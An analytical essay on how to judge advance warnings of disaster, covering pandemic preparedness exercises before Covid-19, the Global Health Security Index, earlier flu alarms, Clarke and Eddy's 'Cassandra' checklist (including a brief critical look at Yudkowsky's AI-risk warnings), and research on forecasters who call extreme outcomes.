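History alone showed that another pandemic was likely within a few decades. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, includes a table of major outbreaks since 1889 that lists six respiratory pandemics before Covid-19. They began in 1889, 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009. Four killed at least a million people each, but only the 1918 influenza killed more than Covid-19, whose toll the Inquiry puts at about 22 million.

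If pandemics arrive at random, at their average rate from 1889 through 2018, the chances of at least one are as follows.

| Type of respiratory pandemic | Number in 130 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6 | 37% | 60% | 75% |
| At least 1 million deaths | 4 | 26% | 46% | 60% |
| At least 20 million deaths | 1 | 7% | 14% | 21% |

These figures are rough because they rest on very few events and the older death tolls are uncertain. But they show that a pandemic warning without a date predicts little. Anyone who gave one in a randomly chosen year had a 37% chance of being right within a decade. Experts had been giving this warning for many years, so hearing it again from the organisers of Event 201 in 2019 gave governments no reason to think 2020 would be more dangerous than 2012.

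An undated warning can still be worth acting on. The organisers cited estimates that pandemics cost the world an average of $570 billion a year, about 0.7% of its output. A government can use such an average to decide how much to spend on laboratories and stockpiles. People who make this argument deserve credit for publicising the risk, but not for foresight.

Predicting a coronavirus pandemic was harder than predicting a pandemic of some kind. In 2023, Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. He knew the outcome by then, but older documents partly support him. Before Covid-19, the World Health Organization (WHO) had listed SARS and MERS, two severe coronavirus diseases, as research priorities. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an infection nobody had yet identified.

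### Four imagined pandemics

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved more than 950 people from British ministries, health services, local emergency groups and prisons. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), they responded to the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths in the UK. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. Most participants worked from their usual offices, while ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

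The report, which officials had finished by July 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of all the plans, some of which referred to organisations that no longer existed. Local officials also doubted that social care could look after the patients whom hospitals planned to discharge, which was probably the exercise's most valuable warning. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a Covid-19 test.

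The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research group, ran a pandemic exercise called Clade X in Washington in May 2018. The center's *Clade X* describes how ten prominent people, several of them former senior officials, played American leaders at meetings of the National Security Council. They had to deal with a virus that a fringe group had engineered and released to reduce the human population. It was a human parainfluenza virus with genetic elements of Nipah, a much deadlier virus, and there was no vaccine. The center's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) gives the scenario's death toll after a year as 150 million, including 15 million Americans. The organisers made six recommendations, including a stronger public health system and the ability to produce new vaccines "within months not years".

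It is hard to find a decision that the Clade X exercise changed. One player, the congresswoman Susan Brooks, was a leading sponsor of the pandemic preparedness law that Congress passed in 2019. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* reports that she also took part when the Washington think tank repeated the exercise. But the law largely renewed programmes that were due for renewal, so Congress would probably have passed something similar anyway.

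The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a much larger exercise, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new H7N9 bird flu in China and carried it home. The stockpiled vaccines did not match the virus but could serve as a first dose, and one class of antiviral drugs still worked. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

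HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) identified several problems that appeared within months. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had neither the legal power to direct other departments nor the money to pay them. It would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and other countries would be trying to buy the same supplies. States did not know how to ask the federal government for help.

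HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about these lessons. The criticism is only partly fair, because HHS issued the report in January 2020, five months after the exercise, and nobody could have built a mask industry in that time. Officials did overcome one obstacle from the exercise, where participants had been unsure whether disaster-relief law covered a pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump declared an emergency under that law, and the disaster agency FEMA took over much of the coordination. Crimson Contagion may have helped officials do this sooner, but showing that would require records of how they decided.

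The Johns Hopkins group held Event 201 in October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. It was the only one of the four exercises with a coronavirus. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes a virus modelled largely on SARS but easier for people with mild symptoms to spread. In the scenario, the virus passes from bats to pigs to people on Brazilian farms and kills 65 million people in 18 months. The designers ruled out a vaccine in the first year. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health spent three and a half hours discussing medical supplies, trade and travel, finance and communication.

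The organisers made seven recommendations, including larger international stockpiles, more capacity to make vaccines, and better ways to counter false information. They also urged governments and transport companies to maintain travel and trade during a severe pandemic, and warned against "unjustified border measures". Several of the places that kept deaths low in 2020, such as Taiwan and New Zealand, restricted travel early. The advice about trade looks better in hindsight than the advice about travel, since countries that closed their borders to people still needed imports. The advice came too late to test, because the footnotes show that the organisers were still working on the recommendations in December 2019.

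| Exercise or event | Pathogen | Deaths | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus, 2016 | Influenza | 200,000–400,000 in the UK | Ordered but not yet available |
| Clade X, 2018 | Engineered parainfluenza virus | 150 million, including 15 million in the US | None |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | H7N9 influenza from China | 586,000 in the US | Poorly matched stockpile |
| Event 201, 2019 | Coronavirus from Brazil | 65 million | None in the first year |
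| Covid-19 | Coronavirus first detected in China | About 22 million, including some 226,000 in the UK | Mass vaccination from December 2020 |

Nobody wrote a scenario that combined the coronavirus from Event 201, the Chinese origin from Crimson Contagion and the British death toll from Cygnus, though a reader can now put them together into something very like Covid-19. The match with Cygnus is also less impressive than it looks. Its designers gave participants no opportunity to stop the virus early, whereas Britain's real toll built up over more than three years despite lockdowns and vaccines. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* gives 932,000 excess deaths in the United States by the end of 2021, about 1.6 times the forecast in Crimson Contagion and a sixteenth of the toll in Clade X.

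The organisers of Event 201 did not claim a successful prediction. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (January 2020) explained that the model's inputs were not similar to the new virus and that nobody was forecasting 65 million deaths from it. The organisers had chosen that figure to make a discussion difficult. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* still presented it as "an estimate" by a panel of experts, though it added that the number was probably far too high.

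The exercises were much better at revealing weaknesses in organisations than at describing the next virus. A shortage of masks or a dispute about who is in charge would hamper the response to almost any severe respiratory pandemic. These findings were specific and were written down before Covid-19, and many proved correct.

### What Britain did with its warnings

British ministers responded to Cygnus at first. According to Hallett, a committee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, and a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board began work the next month. But the board's plan omitted three matters the committee had raised: asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for several kinds of pandemic, and considering more radical ways to control transmission. The board was supposed to finish in early 2018. It did not meet between November 2018 and November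 2019, while officials were busy with Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

The Department of Health and Social Care says in *About Exercise Cygnus* that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". Hallett cites a government progress table in which 14 of the 22 were still incomplete in June 2020. Both can be true, because officials can take an action forward without finishing it, but only Hallett's count indicates how much protection the country had.

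Officials finished one clearly useful piece of work, a draft pandemic influenza bill, after the Cygnus report recommended preparing legal changes in advance. The draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. The Act gave the government emergency powers over matters such as staffing, death registration and court hearings. Without Exercise Cygnus, ministers would probably still have obtained a law, but later or with less preparation.

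Hallett's best-known conclusion is that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The 2019 national risk assessment put the worst case at 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and only 200 for any other new infectious disease. Britain's official Covid-19 toll was about a quarter of the influenza figure and more than 1,100 times the figure for other new diseases. The health department had based the lower estimate on SARS, which spread much less easily than Covid-19, even though its scientific advisers had said in 2013 that a new infection was likely and that they could not estimate its impact.

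Planning for influenza was reasonable, since five of the six earlier respiratory pandemics were certainly influenza and the sixth may have been. The larger mistake was to assume that the government could only cope with a pandemic, not stop it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only partly agreed, because a country also needs a plan for when containment fails. But the assumption left Britain with no system for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Public Health England had prepared to trace only a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease. A correct guess about the pathogen would have helped only if it had led officials to build these systems.

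Exercise Alice, a British exercise less famous than Cygnus, came closer to the questions Covid-19 would raise. Health officials held it in February 2016, eight months before Cygnus. In its scenario, three patients with MERS became 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. They discussed quarantine in hotels, travel restrictions and whether isolation should be voluntary, and listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it did not finish the briefing on South Korea or the comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The association representing English councils did not hear of the exercise until 2022.

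Alice was not a forecast of Covid-19 either, because it involved a small outbreak of a different coronavirus, but it is evidence that a lack of imagination was not Britain's main problem. A SARS exercise in June 2003 had already raised problems with contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Officials met the same problems repeatedly over the next 13 years. Hallett concludes that exercises and reports had become an end in themselves.

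Hallett wrote knowing which virus had come, and some of her criticism is easier to make in hindsight. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for emergency planning, told her that the unit did not have the staff to plan for several pandemics at once. Hallett accepts that nobody could have expected Britain to be fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale. But some of the evidence dates from before the pandemic. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that departments did not use the risk assessment consistently to decide how to prevent emergencies. He raised the matter twice more in 2014.

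Officials remained confident despite these warnings. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that a government review about a year before Covid-19 praised the country's "world-leading capabilities". At an early press conference on the virus, England's deputy chief medical officer called Britain an "international exemplar".

### The rankings of October 2019

The Global Health Security Index gave that confidence some outside support. The Johns Hopkins group, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in the same month as Event 201. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth and New Zealand thirty-fifth. The average score was about 40.

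The index performed poorly in the first comparisons with Covid-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached the conclusion in its title for the rich countries of the OECD. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* describes a study by Baum and colleagues that found poor predictive value across all 195 countries. In several analyses, countries with higher scores had more deaths.

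These results depended heavily on when and how researchers counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the UK over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries had fewer deaths. Rich, well-connected countries may have had outbreaks early and then vaccinated quickly. But a correlation that reverses within about a year is weak evidence for or against the index.

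Countries also differ in the share of Covid-19 deaths they record. A country with few tests and poor death registration can appear to have had few deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* therefore looked at excess deaths, the number above what would normally have occurred, and subtracted reported Covid-19 deaths to find those that official counts had missed. It attributes much of the index's apparent failure to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in high-scoring countries.

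Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made the fullest reply, in BMJ Global Health. They used modelled estimates of excess deaths to correct for under-reporting, then adjusted for age. They calculated each country's expected deaths by applying a reference country's death rates by age to its own mix of ages, and divided its estimated excess deaths by that number. A country with 40,000 excess deaths and 20,000 expected deaths would have a ratio of 2. After they adjusted for national income, countries with higher index scores tended to have lower ratios (estimated coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08).

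This result is a serious answer to the early studies, but it has an important weakness. The researchers report that they found it using excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation but not using those from the WHO or The Economist. Several of them had also helped create the index. The strongest association was with the "risk environment" part of the index, which includes political stability and public infrastructure, so the result may arise partly because well-governed countries do better in a crisis.

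The age adjustment matters most in comparisons between young, poor countries and old, rich ones. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that it barely changed the ranking in a selection of countries with detailed data, where the rank correlation between adjusted and unadjusted figures was above 0.95. Age therefore does not explain the poor results of the two countries at the top of the index. The index probably measures something that helps on average, but it poorly predicted which rich countries would do well. Its researchers relied on published information. Britain had plenty of published plans, but according to Hallett, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, as soon as it faced Covid-19.

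### Swine flu and bird flu

People who recall the warnings before Covid-19 rarely mention earlier alarms that led to large programmes against threats much smaller than officials had feared. In early 1976 a new swine influenza infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Because the virus resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, the US health secretary wrote in a memo that projections showed it would kill a million Americans that year. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

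About 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, but some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people, or about 450. Thirty-two vaccinated people with the syndrome died. The government later paid about $90 million in compensation.

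The decision to prepare was better than its reputation. When Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the affair for the next administration, experts told them that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. The experts gave these figures after the event, so hindsight may have lowered them. Even a 2% chance of a million deaths amounts to 20,000 expected deaths, far more than the vaccine caused. The planners' mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. They could have produced the doses, stored them and waited for a second outbreak. Waiting could have lost some weeks if the virus had returned, but it would have avoided nearly all the harm.

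The next big alarm was H5N1 bird flu. In September 2005 David Nabarro, whom the UN had just appointed to coordinate its response, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The WHO soon favoured a range of 2 million to 7.4 million. President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, and governments bought large stocks of antiviral drugs. Britain spent more than £400 million on Tamiflu alone over the following years. By the end of 2019 the WHO had confirmed 455 human deaths from H5N1 since 2003.

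Nabarro estimated what would happen if a pandemic began, so the absence of one does not prove him wrong. But his highest estimate was 30 times his lowest, which gave governments little help in deciding how much to buy, and newspapers reported the highest. Some of the spending was useful when a new H1N1 influenza appeared in 2009. The United States distributed about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile, many of which it had bought because of bird flu. It then failed to replace most of them, which contributed to the mask shortage in 2020.

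The 2009 outbreak was a pandemic, so the warnings were wrong only about its scale. In July of that year British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, which they cut to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. Hallett puts the official British toll at 457. Researchers later estimated about 284,000 deaths worldwide, many times the 18,449 that laboratories had confirmed. Britain's response cost about £1.2 billion. The United States vaccinated 81 million people, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's biography of a player who had led the government's response. Officials later destroyed tens of millions of unused doses.

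One European vaccine, Pandemrix, caused narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder, in a small number of people. In England the risk was about one case per 55,000 doses given to children and teenagers, and Finland and Sweden reported higher rates. About 30 million Europeans received Pandemrix, and regulators had recorded more than 1,300 cases by 2015.

| Alarm | Feared | What happened | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
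| Swine flu, 1976 | 1 million US deaths | 1 death | $135 million programme, about 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome |
| H5N1, 2005 | 5–150 million deaths worldwide | 455 confirmed deaths by 2019 | $7.1 billion requested in the US, large drug stockpiles elsewhere |
| H1N1, 2009 | 65,000 UK deaths in the worst case | 457 UK deaths, about 284,000 worldwide | £1.2 billion in the UK, more than 1,300 narcolepsy cases in Europe |

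A country can afford to respond to many false alarms if preparation reduces the damage from a real pandemic. The National Audit Office estimated that British government measures during Covid-19 cost about £376 billion. Saving 1% of that would have paid for three responses like the one to swine flu in 2009. But it is hard to know whether a given programme would have saved 1% or nothing.

Alarms cost money, and officials can also draw the wrong lessons from them. Hallett writes that the mild pandemic of 2009 gave British governments a false sense of security. Seven years later, some participants in Cygnus relied on their memories of that pandemic instead of written plans.

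### Experience and foresight

South Korea is the best example of a country that prepared and benefited. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS home from the Middle East, and the disease spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards it added isolation rooms and investigators, built a network of public and private laboratories, and changed the law to speed up the approval of new tests in an emergency. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, officials met test manufacturers within a week and approved the first commercial test on 4 February. By the end of 2021 South Korea had reported about 11 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 250 in the United States.

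The reforms after MERS cannot explain the whole difference, since South Koreans also wore masks readily and the government could trace people through their phones and bank cards. But the testing system came directly from those reforms, as the laws and their dates show.

Exercise Alice allows an unusually close comparison with South Korea, because British officials were considering that country's MERS outbreak within a year of it. They knew about the quarantine and had seen the case for expanding testing. South Korea carried out its reforms after an outbreak that killed 38 people, frightened the public and discredited the health ministry. The British exercise produced a list of 12 actions that nobody was responsible for carrying out. South Korea evidently acted because it had been through the outbreak, since Britain had much the same information from the exercise and did not act.

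Experience of an earlier outbreak did not guarantee a good response to Covid-19, and some places responded well without it. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, and a public inquiry there gave detailed advice on protecting health workers. Ontario nevertheless let a stockpile of about 55 million respirator masks expire, and hospitals were short of them in 2020. New Zealand had never had a serious SARS or MERS outbreak and, like Britain, had a plan designed for influenza. It closed its borders, locked down early and had almost no excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. Its remoteness helped, but its leaders also changed their strategy within weeks when they saw that the influenza plan did not fit.

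Foresight may have helped South Korea respond to Covid-19. Reuters reported in March 2020 that about two dozen of the country's disease experts had held a tabletop exercise on 17 December 2019, in which a family caught an unknown pneumonia after a trip to China. The experts worked out a method for identifying an unfamiliar coronavirus, and it was ready when the first suspected cases appeared. One of them attributed the timing to luck. The exercise became known because its scenario matched the outbreak, so the match itself is weak evidence of foresight. The exercise was useful because the participants would have to do the testing themselves, and they finished with a procedure they could use.

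Earlier vaccine research produced a larger benefit, but it is very hard to tell how much of that research came from experience and how much from foresight. While working on MERS, American scientists found how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used this method in their Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists knew from SARS and MERS which family of viruses to study, so this was a response to experience. But neither disease was a large commercial market, and some of the money came from organisations preparing for outbreaks that had not happened. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA gave Moderna up to $25 million in 2013 to develop vaccines and treatments that could be made quickly against new threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and foundations launched in 2017 after the Ebola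 epidemic in West Africa, financed a MERS vaccine at Oxford that used the same technology as the university's later Covid-19 vaccine.

These funders paid for methods that scientists could adapt to many viruses once a genome was available, so they did not need to know which virus would come or when. Chinese researchers published the genome on 11 January 2020, Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and Britain began mass vaccination on 8 December. Watson and colleagues (2022) calculated that vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year, while Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) put the total up to October 2024 at about 2.5 million. Even the lower estimate would make this research the most valuable preparation before Covid-19, yet the designers of Event 201 had considered a vaccine impossible in the first year.

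Some of the preparation that helped with Covid-19 was made for a no-deal Brexit, which never happened. Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for that outcome, took staff away from Britain's pandemic planning, but Hallett also heard that it had left the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told her it had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the lost year of pandemic work may well have done more harm than the stockpiles did good, but the government did have the extra medicines.

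## Judging warnings by the people who were right

Governments cannot prepare for every danger experts describe, so they need a way to choose among warnings. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy proposed looking closely at the people who give them. Clarke had coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House and was known for his concern about al-Qaeda before September 2001. Eddy, a former National Security Council official, runs an intelligence firm. They call an expert who correctly predicts a disaster and is ignored a Cassandra, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

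### From seven disasters to a checklist

Clarke told Big Think that the idea came from official investigations after disasters, which almost always found an expert who had seen the disaster coming. He and Eddy looked for what seven such experts had in common, then examined seven living experts whose warnings might also prove right.

Their checklist, the "Cassandra coefficient", has four headings: the person giving the warning, the decision-makers, the issue and the critics. Garber (2017) counts 24 factors under them in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*. Some concern the warner, such as an off-putting personality. Others are reasons officials fail to act, such as that the event has never happened before or that nobody is clearly responsible for dealing with it. In James Altucher's *Why Warnings Matter*, Eddy adds that Cassandras rely on data, question what most people believe,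 feel personally responsible and tend to be anxious.

One of the seven past cases is Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) six times to report that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. Madoff claimed to trade more options than existed in the market. Clarke told Big Think that the SEC's lawyers did not understand the mathematics, and Eddy says they found Markopolos obnoxious. In a surviving written warning from November 2005, Markopolos told the SEC that Madoff was very probably running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fund pays old investors with new investors' money. Madoff confessed to this three years later.

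The checklist is unreliable even in this case. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied it to Madoff, scored Markopolos high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, and concluded that the book's advice would have given the warning a somewhat low priority. The reviewer expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with these scores. If readers can disagree this much when they know the outcome, officials who do not know it will probably disagree more.

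Markopolos' next famous warning came in 2019, when he accused General Electric of a $38 billion accounting fraud while working with a hedge fund that would profit if the shares fell. The SEC fined the company $200 million the following year for misleading investors about its power and insurance businesses, but nobody has established a fraud close to the size he alleged.

Another case is Ivor van Heerden, the deputy director of Louisiana State University's hurricane centre. *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's essay in The Pennsylvania Gazette, describes how van Heerden modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded that the levees could not withstand a hurricane as powerful as Katrina, which flooded the city in August 2005. He was right about the danger but partly wrong about how the city would flood. The models mostly showed water pouring over the levees, but several floodwalls gave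 way before the water reached the top.

Van Heerden was also less isolated than the word "Cassandra" suggests. Newspapers had described the threat in detail, and in July 2004 emergency officials rehearsed their response to a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans. The university decided not to renew his contract in 2009, more than three years after the storm, by which time he had publicly blamed the Army Corps of Engineers for the failed floodwalls. Clarke wrongly describes this as the university firing him for predicting the flood.

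The chapter on artificial intelligence is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that AI much smarter than people would probably wipe out humanity unless its designers gave it the right goals from the start. In a commentary published with the book, Clarke and Eddy ask whether he is a modern Cassandra but do not answer. Several of their factors fit his case: the disaster would be unprecedented, no international body can track everyone trying to build such a system, and Yudkowsky has made the problem his life's work.

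Other factors fit him poorly. Clarke says Cassandras usually run the programme that collects the data and have typically never predicted a disaster before. In 2017 Yudkowsky had arguments about superintelligence but nothing comparable to a storm-surge model. In 1999, at about 20, he had also argued that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably destroy humanity unless something intervened. The book may also have exaggerated how many experts agreed with him. It says nearly every expert in the field expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. Bayesian Investor puts the share at less than half and suspects the book confused an intelligence explosion with the arrival of human-level AI.

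Clarke also says that Cassandras become more insistent when people ignore them. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, fits this pattern too, since it turned from technical research to raising the alarm after about 2022 (MIRI, 2025). But people whose warnings are mistaken also get louder when ignored.

### The mistaken warners

Eddy told Altucher that "everybody in our book who was right" was a proven technical expert. That would help officials pick out correct warnings only if people who gave false warnings were less often experts. The seven past cases include no such people, so they can't be used to check this. In an invented example, 110 people warn of disasters and ten are right. Nine of those ten are technical experts, but so are 90 of the 100 who are wrong, so the experts are no more likely to be right than the others.

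| | Have the trait | Lack the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Share who were right | 9% | 9% | 9% |

A warner with the trait is no more likely to be right than one without it, because the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Anyone who studied only the top row would miss this. They would see that 90% of successful warners have the trait and conclude that officials should look for it. If only 30 of the mistaken warners had the trait, the top row would be the same, but looking for the trait would help, because about 23% of the people with it would be right, compared with just over 1% of those without it.

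Expertise probably helps somewhat, as does Clarke's rule against people who predict a new disaster every year, because applying it means counting their misses. His other main test is less convincing. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke said that Cassandras show their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong, and that nobody can. This is a good test if someone independent reports the result. But a mistaken warner may also believe that nobody has answered his argument, and some arguments are hard to refute because they contain little that anyone can check.

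The book also limits its seven past cases to warners who were ignored. An irritating manner may explain why officials ignored Markopolos but have nothing to do with why he was right. To separate the two, Clarke and Eddy would also have needed people who were right and heeded. In their chapter on the Fukushima nuclear accident, Bayesian Investor noticed one such person, whose tsunami warning had led a company to protect a different Japanese nuclear site. He was disappointed that the book found little to distinguish this person from the warners officials ignored, except perhaps being more confident or louder.

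Clarke and Eddy's best defence is that they do not claim to have a formula. Garber reports that they want analysts to use their own judgement, with the factors as a guide. On this view, the checklist helps a warner get a hearing, and other experts then decide whether the warning is correct. Even if only one warner in 11 is right, an official might find that person by holding 11 meetings, which is a small effort compared with the damage of about $125 billion that Katrina caused.

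The table supports this defence. If a trait is equally common among warners who are right and warners who are wrong, it is a bad reason to believe or dismiss someone. The SEC should not have discounted Markopolos because he was unpleasant, and officials should not reject a prediction merely because nothing like it has happened before. Much of the checklist is sound as a list of bad reasons for ignoring a warning.

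Clarke has gone further, writing in The Pennsylvania Gazette that the shared attributes should let people "distinguish in advance" between someone likely to be right and a scaremonger, and that the living experts in the book are "very likely to be right". One of them, the climate scientist James Hansen, warned that the sea could rise much faster than official projections. Clarke told the MIT audience that it could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even 6 metres by 2075 would now require an average of about 12 centimetres a year, more than 25 times the recent rate. Melting ice sheets could speed up the rise, but a warning this extreme needs evidence about ice, which Hansen's resemblance to van Heerden doesn't provide.

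### Economists who called the extremes

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied forecasters who had been wrong as well as those who had been right. They used the Wall Street Journal's surveys of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome or forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction (FT Alphaville, *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?*, 2011). They compared each economist's success at calling extreme outcomes with the same person's accuracy across all forecasts.

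Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall. The economist who predicted the most extremes correctly, six, had the worst record in the study. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a Harvard Business Review interview, Denrell (2013) says this person's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. He also describes Sung Won Sohn, who correctly expected high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

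NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* attributes the pattern to people who overreact to signals. Suppose most economists expect 2% inflation, and new evidence points to 6%. If inflation has usually landed about a quarter of the way from the consensus to the figure such evidence suggested, the sensible forecast is 3%. Someone who ignores that record and forecasts 6% will be badly wrong most of the time, but will look brilliant when inflation does reach 6%.

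*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to show how misleading it can be to judge forecasts only after extreme events. It compared the best possible forecast, which used all the available information, with one that always added 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the best forecast missed by 0.64 on average and the exaggerated one by 2.51. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the smaller average error, 1.16 against 1.35, so anyone who looked only at those cases would choose the worse forecaster.

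*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that some studies of weather models evaluate only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred, so they do not penalise false alarms. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For disaster warnings, this would mean collecting all the flood warnings and counting how many were followed by a flood, instead of starting with a flood and looking for someone who had warned of it.

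A contributor to the investors' blog Daily Speculations fairly objects that Denrell and Fang's study covers only three years. If the survey took place every six months, as FT Alphaville says, there were only about seven rounds, and all the economists were forecasting the same few outcomes. The contributor also objects that people who make many extreme forecasts will naturally have larger errors, but this largely restates Denrell and Fang's explanation. An economist who made bold forecasts only when they were justified could have scored well on both measures, but few did. The blog gives the correlation between the extreme-call score and average error as 0.53, so the tendency was clear but had plenty of exceptions.

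Whether a successful bold prediction shows competence depends on how good the forecaster's evidence was, so Denrell goes too far when he says that such predictions reveal nothing about it. Sohn drew a conclusion about the whole American economy from one jeans maker. Markopolos compared Madoff's claimed trades with the number of options that existed, and evidence that strong justifies an extreme conclusion. A more moderate conclusion about Madoff would have been less accurate.

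### What this means for scenario writers

Denrell and Fang's result applies most directly to a writer who publishes one dramatic scenario and calls it the most likely future on weak evidence. If the scenario comes true, the writer may be someone who habitually reads too much into small signs, so readers should check the writer's earlier predictions before trusting the next one. Scenario writers also often have a strong incentive to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who are judged only after extreme events gain by overstating the danger, because nobody checks the forecast if the event does not happen.

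The result applies much less to a planner who writes several scenarios to test a decision. The planner may have included an extreme scenario to find out what would make the decision fail, so it need not reflect an overreaction. The result also doesn't apply to someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance and recommends a cheap precaution. The economists in the study each had to name a single number, so they could not express a small risk of something terrible.

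Average accuracy is also the wrong standard for some purposes. FT Alphaville notes that the consensus of economists tends to miss even ordinary recessions, so an official who listened only to the most accurate forecasters on average might get no warning of one. It also defends the economist Nouriel Roubini's 2006 speech about the American housing market. The speech's argument that falling house prices would damage the wider financial system would have been useful even if the recession had been mild. A scenario that identifies a real weakness is useful in the same way, and people can check the weakness without waiting for the disaster.

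### Ehrlich's famines

*Warnings* briefly discusses predictions that failed, including the population bomb. In *The Population Bomb*, the book that made the phrase famous, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and wrote that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". The book went through twelve printings in less than two years. Dixon (2017), in *#EarthDay2017 Are We Prepared for Overpopulation?*, writes that later editions moved the famines to the 1980s and that nothing of the sort happened.

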